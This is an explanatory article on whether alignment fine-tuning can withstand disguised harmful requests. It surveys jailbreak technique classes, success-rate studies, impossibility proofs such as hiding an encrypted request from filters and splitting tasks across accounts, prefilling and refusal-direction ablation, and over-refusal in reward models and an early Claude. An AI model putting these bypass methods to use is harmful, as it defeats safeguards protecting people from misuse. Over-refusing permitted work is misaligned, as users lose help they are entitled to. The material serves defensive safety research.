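# Can alignment fine-tuning be made robust to disguised harmful requests?

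## What alignment fine-tuning teaches and what counts as a disguised request

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web. Alignment fine-tuning then trains the model to do what its users want and to refuse to help with harm, which turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A disguised request is a harmful request that someone has reworded, encoded, embedded in other material or split into parts so that the model does not treat it as harmful. A disguised request that works is one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets past a model's training or the filters around it to obtain help that the developer wanted refused.

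Whether fine-tuning can be made robust to disguised requests became a separate question in October 2023, when researchers argued that safety training aimed at requests with a single intent misses requests that hide one intent inside another. Evaluating that argument requires some knowledge of what the training rewards.

### From text predictor to assistant

A pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) shows the difference with half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same model, named Bush, gave his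 dates in office and stopped. Both models had the fact, but fine-tuning changed what the second one did with it. Refusal training similarly changes when a model gives an answer, and it is not designed to delete what the model learned in pre-training.

Most later work builds on the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The method has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the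 fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made higher-scoring answers more likely. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In simplified notation, the objective that Lambert gives for the reinforcement learning step is:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

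Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model's score. E is the average over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. The second term penalizes drift, where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the same model as it was when the step began, KL measures how far apart their answer probabilities have moved, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximize the score without restraint ends up with answers that score well but don't help anyone.

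This step scores whole answers, so it can teach a model what to avoid, which is useful for refusal, whereas example answers only show it what to imitate. But the objective averages scores only over the prompts that developers put into training. If none of those prompts hides a harmful request inside a play script, for example, the objective doesn't directly reward refusing one, and the model's behaviour depends on how well it generalises from the plain requests in its training.

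The preferences can also come from an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, started with assistants trained on human feedback about helpfulness only, and used feedback from an AI model to make them harmless. Anthropic still uses a similar approach. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses its written statement of values for Claude directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

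Training has also grown longer since 2022. The fully public Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and a final stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models now go through many rounds of this kind of training, according to Lambert, and their developers do not publish the full details. Outsiders therefore seldom know which disguises, if any, a commercial model's training included, so it is hard to tell whether a refusal comes from generalization or from memorizing a similar example.

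### Two aims that can pull apart

Alignment fine-tuning aims to make a model do what the user wants and refuse to do harm, and early work shows that these aims can conflict. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritize helpfulness during training. In the final evaluation, they asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, because those were what they cared about. They left the design decisions needed to reconcile the two aims for later.

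At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some workers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, so the two aims sometimes rank answers in opposite orders. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example with two answers to a question about becoming a killer, where the fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that reward models could learn both aims from mixed data, that larger ones did so better, and that assistants trained on the mixture were much harder to provoke into harmful answers than assistants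 trained only for helpfulness.

The opposite failure is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models trained only on harmlessness data had learned to prefer refusals regardless of the request. On one pair of tests, they preferred the right answer 98.67% of the time when it was a refusal, and 5.76% of the time when it was to help.

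The models with mixed training were less lopsided but lost some accuracy both on requests they should refuse and on those they should help with. Of the cases on those two tests that at least one specialised model had judged correctly, the mixed models also got 86% right where refusal was correct and 68% right where help was. On several other tests, in which the worse answer looks helpful on the surface, the share fell to about a quarter. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues saw the conflict between helping and refusing ease as models got larger, so the numbers probably overstate it for today's assistants. They still show why a figure for resistance to attack means little without one for over-refusal, since a model can resist every disguised request by refusing everything.

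Developers now write down how a model should settle such conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists harmful instructions as a separate risk because an assistant can do damage by following them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the remedy is to rank instructions by authority. Fixed safety limits override a user's request for help with a bomb, but a user who asks to be insulted for fun can override the weaker default against abuse. Anthropic gives Claude heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values, and provides for supplementary guidelines on specific topics, including jailbreaking strategies.

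A ranking of this sort helps only if the model recognizes that there is a conflict. Suppose a bookshop tells its assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. Another customer wants help with a writing exercise, the detective's diary entry for the night after the case closed. This is an ordinary writing task, which training rewards the assistant for doing well. The customer hasn't explicitly asked for a spoiler, but a good entry would reveal the murderer and break the rule. The assistant could also be too cautious and refuse every diary entry, including one about the first chapter.

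### Techniques and composite attacks

Most disguises for harmful requests fall into a few classes:

- Fictional and role frames present the request as part of a story, a game or a character's speech.
- Document formats present it as a gap to fill in a text, a form or a piece of code, so that answering looks like completing a file.
- Encodings and translation change the letters or the language while keeping the meaning.
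- False authority adds a claim that the developer, an official body or some policy has already approved the answer.
- Splitting spreads the request over several turns, none of which looks alarming alone; among the cases in *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) is a conversation whose deceptive purpose emerges only as the turns add up.

A technique is one basic way of disguising a request, and a composite attack combines two or more. The bookshop customer who asks for the diary entry in Welsh, laid out as a library catalogue record, is combining three techniques in a harmless request. These definitions follow *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, which calls techniques "primitives". Some of the study's techniques carry the harmful request, while others only support it, for instance by lending it authority or changing its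 form. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a narrower category, "mixed attacks", which must combine techniques from at least two of its main groups.

The problem is large because attackers can combine techniques. Timm and colleagues gathered 67 techniques from published papers, code repositories and online communities, adapted them and added a few of their own. Even with at most one encoding or similar transformation per attack, there were more than 100 million valid combinations. That count excludes attacks that someone adjusts after seeing how the target responds. No training set can include them all, so a developer who wants a model to refuse combined attacks has to hope that it learns something general from a sample.

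Researchers do not agree on how to classify these attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into seven families, including persuasion and overloading a model's attention, neither of which fits neatly into the classes above. The benchmark group MLCommons lists seventeen mechanisms in eight categories. These differences matter because the classification determines what counts as a new attack.

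### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Judging what counts as a success is difficult, and studies use different standards. Some count a success whenever the model does not openly refuse, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some require an answer that actually serves the harmful purpose. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, list these differences among the reasons they could not always reproduce published rates.

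One study gave eight models with openly available weights 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then under eleven attacks, each in a single turn. Disguising the requests raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. For violent crime, where the models almost always refused the plain request, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and template attacks succeeded most often, at 35.7%, followed by structured wrappers at 32.8%. Encodings and several other classes of attack succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, though the low rate for encodings may only mean that some models could not read the text.

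The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Compared with human labels, the automated judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged about 37.9% of answers even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. The judge's accuracy evidently varies with the material, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as precise.

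Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, possibly because they had learned to refuse requests that look like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may also reject harmless requests with the same disguise, in which case its apparent robustness would be over-refusal.

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on attacks paired with safe responses. Researchers then check whether the training generalizes by testing the model on held-out attacks, which were not used in training. How much such a test shows depends on how different the held-out attacks are from the training attacks. A new wording of a familiar technique is an easy test, a new combination of familiar techniques is harder, and a class of disguise absent from training is harder still. A paper that reports success on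 "unseen" attacks may have used any of these tests. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret for a related reason, to prevent developers from tuning a model to the test without making it more robust in general.

### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a trained model on its own. A deployed system adds standing instructions from the company that runs it, the earlier conversation, results from search and other tools, and often a filter, which is a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. In a web application, the model may also read pages or messages in which a stranger has hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A refusal may therefore not come from fine-tuning at all, and a filter may block a harmful answer before the user sees it. Maple and colleagues expect systems with such guards to resist attack better than bare models, and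 to do better still when the underlying model is more resilient. Their first results do not test either expectation.

The 2023 argument leaves three questions that need different kinds of evidence. Can a model that has learned to refuse some disguised requests also refuse disguises that were not in its training? Does training on composite attacks close the gap left by training on single techniques? How large is the residual risk, meaning the chance and severity of harm once all safeguards are in place, in the applications people use?

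## Theoretical results on what training can and cannot guarantee

Tests show only that a model refuses the disguises somebody has tried. Guaranteeing that it will refuse all the others would require a proof. Since 2023, researchers have published some proofs that a certain kind of defence must fail and a few that a certain kind of training must help. All of these proofs assume simplified models and attackers, so the main question in reading them is whether the simplifications fit real models and attackers.

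### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes a behaviour unlikely without removing it. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone types a prompt. Alignment fine-tuning makes α small. A prompt then works as evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source after a prompt s are:

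odds after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that the ill-behaved source would be much more likely to produce therefore shifts weight towards that source, and the model continues with similar text. In the bookshop example, such a prompt might contain several paragraphs of chat that give away the endings of other novels.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. The ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved after any prompt, and its text must stay distinguishable from the other source's, so that each new sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence on average. Wolf and colleagues call that amount β (it has nothing to do with the β in the training objective), and each sentence multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. The proof draws sentences from the ill-behaved source until the accumulated evidence outweighs the small α. The number of sentences this takes is at most:

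(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is the gap that may remain between the model's behaviour and the ill-behaved source's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 5, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 485 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148.

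| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

If further training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences. Other defences also lengthen the prompt the attacker needs. A standing instruction to behave well adds an amount proportional to its own length, and picking the best of n answers adds a term that grows with log n. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more.

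Wolf and colleagues tested their prediction of how much prompting it takes to make a model misbehave. They prompted Llama 2 13B Chat with sentences generated by a copy they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and it lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the prediction. But the behaviours they tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the result may not apply to giving competent help with something dangerous.

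The theorem's first assumption is the doubtful one, because it requires an ill-behaved source that survives training intact and that a prompt can single out. A standard language model gives every sentence at least a tiny probability, but that alone does not satisfy the assumption. Training the model to refuse after exactly the prompts that single out the source would change the source itself, and the theorem would no longer apply.

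*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning does this. It fitted a similar Bayesian formula to the way models pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt, with one term for the behaviour's initial probability and others for how readily the model learns it from examples. A comparison of the pre-trained and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B showed that alignment had lowered only the initial probability. In small models trained on artificial data, enough fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour even when the prompt was full of examples, though larger models needed more of it. The mixture picture thus fits ordinary fine-tuning of one real model fairly well, but it may not hold for heavier training. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times higher in the aligned model than in the pre-trained one, and they conjecture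 that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 add less than their titles suggest. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that some harmful output remains possible when training only shifts probabilities and filters have limited power. In their tests, the harmful share fell as filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. However, they counted harm by keywords, which can flag a warning as easily as an instruction, so the remaining share may be an artifact of the measurement.

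*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet one requirement on a region of harmful inputs and a different one on a region of benign inputs. The proof assumes that the functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two analytic functions that agree on any open region agree everywhere in the connected space around it, so the two requirements would have to be the same. A model could still come extremely close to meeting both. The proof also doesn't directly apply to real prompts, which are sequences of discrete symbols and don't form open regions.

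### Meaning that a filter cannot read

If a model can still behave harmfully after training, a developer can add a filter. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge harm from the meaning of a text. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Only some programs behave maliciously, so no filter can judge all code correctly.

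Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers. The theorem also allows for a filter that is right about nearly all the code people ask for. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, derives limits on safeguards from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but here too, proving that a checker must fail somewhere does not prove that it fails often.

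The second argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible encoding its user describes, and the filter sees only the model's output and has no information about which encodings the user can reverse. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some encoding turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The bookshop assistant's remark about the weather could be a code for the murderer's name. A filter that must stop forbidden content in every encoding therefore has to block all output, unless it forbids nothing.

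The proof is valid, but its conditions are demanding. The filter must treat a text as forbidden if someone might be able to decode it into something forbidden, and it must ignore the prompt, where the user would normally have described the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues say that the result does not apply to filters that read the input and output together. They also noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes with complicated encodings, but this protection weakens as models improve.

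Filters that do read the prompt are the subject of Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards, as filters usually must to be affordable. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known kind asks for the value of

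r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p · q

for two large primes p and q. Someone who knows p and q can use a shortcut. Everyone else, by assumption, has to square a number t times, one step after another.

In their proof, Ball and colleagues hide a request inside harmless-looking text. A program that generates prompts makes many random choices among words. They replace the random numbers behind those choices with an encrypted request, whose key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. Encrypted data looks random, so the prompt looks just like the program's ordinary output. They design the model to recover the hidden data, spend the time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. The filter cannot solve the puzzle in the time it has, and distinguishing these prompts from harmless ones in any other way would require breaking the cryptography.

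So there exist models that no fast prompt filter can protect. This does not show that anyone has released such a model, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs behaves in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had regarded as an edge case. A second theorem extends the result to output filters, including ones more powerful than the model, but it relies on a standard of harm that nobody can apply by reading the output.

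For disguised requests, the realistic part of the result is that a capable model may understand something that a filter using less compute misses. The main theorem does not cover training, or filters that are as capable as the model or can read its internal workings. Ball and colleagues conclude that the model itself has to judge harm. This makes robust refusal more valuable, but does not show that fine-tuning can produce it.

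### Harmless pieces that add up

Refusal and filtering both depend on finding something harmful in a request or an answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can get around this by asking for the parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and combining them elsewhere. Similarly, a bookshop customer trying to learn how a mystery ends might ask which characters were away on the night of the murder, then which of them inherit, then who is left-handed. None of the answers gives away the ending, but together they may identify the murderer.

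This argument is limited because the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Any forbidden text is made of harmless letters, but the letters help only someone who already knows the text. How much the pieces help varies from case to case.

A follow-up by Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measures a leak as the amount by which a model's answers raise an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers do not interact, k answers leak at most kε. A developer can enforce such a limit by withholding answers at random, but this makes the model less useful to honest users. Suppose the most revealing single answer could leak 0.1 units and the developer will tolerate 1 unit over 100 questions. Each answer may then leak 0.01 units on average, so the developer has to withhold nine out of ten answers on that subject.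 The paper also proves that, in general, capping what attackers can learn also caps what an honest user with a similar question can learn. In its experiments, splitting questions extracted significantly more forbidden information than a standard jailbreak in three of four comparisons.

A service that remembers earlier requests can do better, provided that it knows which ones belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analysed attackers who spread the pieces over accounts that the service cannot connect. Blocking one necessary piece is enough to stop a task. But if honest users ask for the same piece in ways that look the same, the service cannot block the attacker without also blocking some of them. With one attempt per piece, the lowest attack success rate that any defence can reach is:

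max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of honest requests the service is willing to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. In one version of the benchmark, 91 harmful tasks break into 365 pieces, with one honest request for each piece. To stop every task, the service would have to block 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. If it were willing to block only 1%, it would stop about 4% of the harmful tasks.

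Defence is easier if honest users return under familiar accounts while attackers arrive under new ones. The service can then block newcomers who ask for a sensitive piece, with little harm to regular users. Attackers can overcome much of this advantage by retrying. In simulations, an attacker who learned from each "allow" or "block" succeeded 99.4% of the time, against 47.2% for one who stuck to a fixed approach. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence. None reliably stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

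These were programming tasks in computer security. Sun and colleagues screened 491 and kept only the 262 that their attacker's model could split and reassemble, so splitting does not always work, at least for an attacker with a mid-sized open model. For cases where it does work, they propose reliable identity checks, a price for opening new accounts and control over how people use the answers. They do not propose better refusal training, because no single request in the series warrants a refusal.

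### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

The most encouraging theorem concerns adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often meaningless to people, that an attacker's program appends to a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but generating long ones for adversarial training takes a lot of compute. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on short ones can be enough. To resist suffixes of length M, a developer needs to train on suffixes whose length grows only as √M. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the training suffixes have to become twice as long.

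The proof replaces the language model with a much simpler system, a single-layer transformer with linear attention that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. The attacker may add M corrupted examples, each within a fixed distance of a genuine one. Fu and colleagues work out what the system converges to under adversarial training, using an upper bound on the true training loss, and then bound its error under attack. The bound has the form:

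error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

N is the number of genuine examples, d is the size of each example, and M_test and M_train are the numbers of corrupted examples in testing and in training. Only the last term depends on the attack, and it stays constant if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. The other terms remain, so the theorem limits how fast the error grows with longer attacks but does not guarantee that the error is small.

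Fu and colleagues then trained five open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cut the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for suffixes of 50 tokens. When the test used the same attack method as the training, success rates followed the predicted ratio on all five models. With two other suffix methods, this pattern appeared on only some models, and attacks using two more methods mostly failed regardless of length.

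The attacks without suffixes are more relevant to disguised requests. One of them, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 84% of the time before training and between 42% and 55% afterwards, with no steady improvement from training on longer suffixes. The success rate of an attack based on nested fiction fell from 76% to zero. Training therefore gives some protection against disguises it did not include, but the theorem does not predict how much. Fu and colleagues checked usefulness on ordinary instructions, which does not show how much over-refusal the training caused.

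*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a later theorem about a method that takes less computation. The method perturbs the numerical vectors that represent words instead of searching for actual text. Larger perturbations in training give a better bound on the error. The proof again uses linear transformers.

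Other guarantees apply to real models but cover only small changes to a prompt. SmoothLLM, an early example, makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once some number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero, and replaced the guarantee with a probabilistic one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines random deletions with extra fine-tuning, and certifies that a model stays safe against every variant of a prompt within a set number of edits. On Llama 3, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. However, rewriting a request as a scene in a play changes nearly every word, which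 far exceeds any such limit. Methods that train an attacker model and a defender model together can offer a broader guarantee, but only at an equilibrium that real training may not reach.

### Low averages and people who search

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one disguised request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 such requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Over 100,000 such requests, the model would give about ten harmful answers on average.

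An average failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that each of the 100,000 requests fails once in 10,000 attempts, or that ten of them fail every time and the rest never do. Ordinary users almost never see a harmful answer in either case. But in the second case, an attacker has to find only one of the ten requests and can then use it as often as they like. Average-case robustness is robustness to requests drawn at random, while worst-case robustness is robustness to the best request an attacker can find. Because the training objective for alignment fine-tuning is an average, a model can score very well on it and still fail every time on a handful of requests.

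Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate the worst case from small tests. They sampled many answers to each request, which gives the request a probability p of producing a harmful answer even if most of its answers are refusals. The chance of at least one harmful answer across n requests is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They found that the largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so a developer can extrapolate from the ten highest in a test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, which is no longer true once attackers adapt. With more than 100 million known ways to combine techniques, the original test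 also leaves many unsampled.

Attackers' limited time and money weaken some of the impossibility results more than others. The main theorem by Ball and colleagues needs a model specially built to look for a puzzle hidden in its prompt and follow the instructions it decrypts. An attacker can't put that behaviour into a model someone else has trained, whatever their budget. Wolf and colleagues used short prompts, but these came from a misbehaving copy of the model, and making such a copy requires access to the weights of that model or a similar one. Splitting a task across accounts is much easier, requiring only some patience, a few identities and a weaker model to do the planning.

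*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a lower limit on the number of queries an attacker needs to find a jailbreak by trial and error. The limit is inversely proportional to the information each response leaks. If an attacker needs 10 bits in total and each response leaks a hundredth of a bit, the search takes at least 1,000 queries. At half a bit per response, it could take as few as 20. Experiments on seven models followed this inverse pattern. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its word probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query and cut the typical jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. Developers can therefore make attacks require many more queries by hiding that information, even if they cannot rule attacks out. The protection is weakest against universal jailbreaks, since one person can do the search and everyone else can reuse the result until the developer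 blocks it.

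## Studies of model internals: why learned refusal misses some disguises

The theorems describe simplified models, so they cannot explain why a particular model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but answers the same request in disguise. Researchers first looked for the reason by comparing which disguises worked. Since 2024 they have also measured what happens inside models whose weights are public.

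### Explanations from 2023 and 2024

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why learned refusal fails. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. Once the model follows them and begins to cooperate, pre-training makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses much more varied data than safety training, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover, such as reading encoded text. It may use these abilities to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

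They tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. With GPT-4, an attack that dictates how the answer must open worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting, as competing objectives would predict. The evidence for mismatched generalization came from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a common encoding, and gave harmful answers to 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack.

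Composite attacks succeeded most often, and the most elaborate one worked on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. A simpler composite of three techniques succeeded on 21 of the 32 requests with Claude. Used alone, the techniques succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests, or at most 17 in total, so at least four requests got through only in combination. With GPT-4, the composite's successes did not exceed the sum of the separate ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, tested mismatched generalization with combinations of techniques that a model resists individually, and reports that the results confirm it.

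Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented as the same kinds of role play, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They had no access to the models' internals or training data, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect.

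In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much alignment changes a model's predictions at each token of an answer. They used 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared the aligned and pre-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. For both models, the predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and little afterwards. The aligned models opened about 96% of their answers with a stock refusal phrase. The pre-trained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with a stock apology. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

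The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows why this is fragile:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the answer. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if a prompt gets the model to produce h₁, the model still completes the harmful answer 80% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

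"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" describes alignment that mainly affects the opening of an answer as shallow, and traces it to the training data. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which soon almost always open with a refusal, so it has little effect on what the model would write after a different opening.

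To remedy this, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The attack's success rate fell to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and to 4.5% with 40. An adversarial suffix attack still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

These tests did not include role play or rewording. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later tested recovery training on five models against six attacks, some of which used these disguises. The attacks' average success rate fell from 28.4% to 11.1%, but on Gemma 2 9B it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Recovery training evidently protects less dependably when the disguise changes how the model interprets the request. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request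 before deciding whether to answer, so that training affects that assessment rather than a stock phrase.

### Probes, directions and ablation

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

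To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations and watch the answers. A common method starts from the difference between two averages:

r = mean(h | harmful requests) − mean(h | harmless requests)

Here h is an activation and r is a direction in the space of activations. If r controls refusal, adding it while the model reads a harmless request should make the model refuse. Ablation does the reverse, removing the part of each activation that lies along r:

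h′ = h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Coalson and Hong used this method, introduced by Arditi and colleagues (2024), and found that ablating a single direction sharply raised the rate of harmful answers in all four models they examined. The six attacks they studied also weakened that direction, by up to 83%. Disguising a request may therefore have a similar but less complete effect, produced through the prompt rather than by changing the model's internals.

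### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of three to eight billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then gave harmful answers to 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Given one of each, a probe scored the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time, about as often as before the fine-tuning.

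This experiment damaged refusal through training rather than disguise, so it shows only that refusal can be damaged while the information the probes detect survives. The researchers also trained a new probe for each version of a model, so the versions may store that information differently.

The same work suggests that shallow alignment is not the full explanation. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B assigned at least 90% probability to starting with a refusal on 32 test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content on 22 of them. A stock apology was nearly enough to keep a pre-trained model safe, but it did not stop a model that had learned to comply. Tian and colleagues therefore propose both preserving the original model's first-token probabilities and training on complete refusals.

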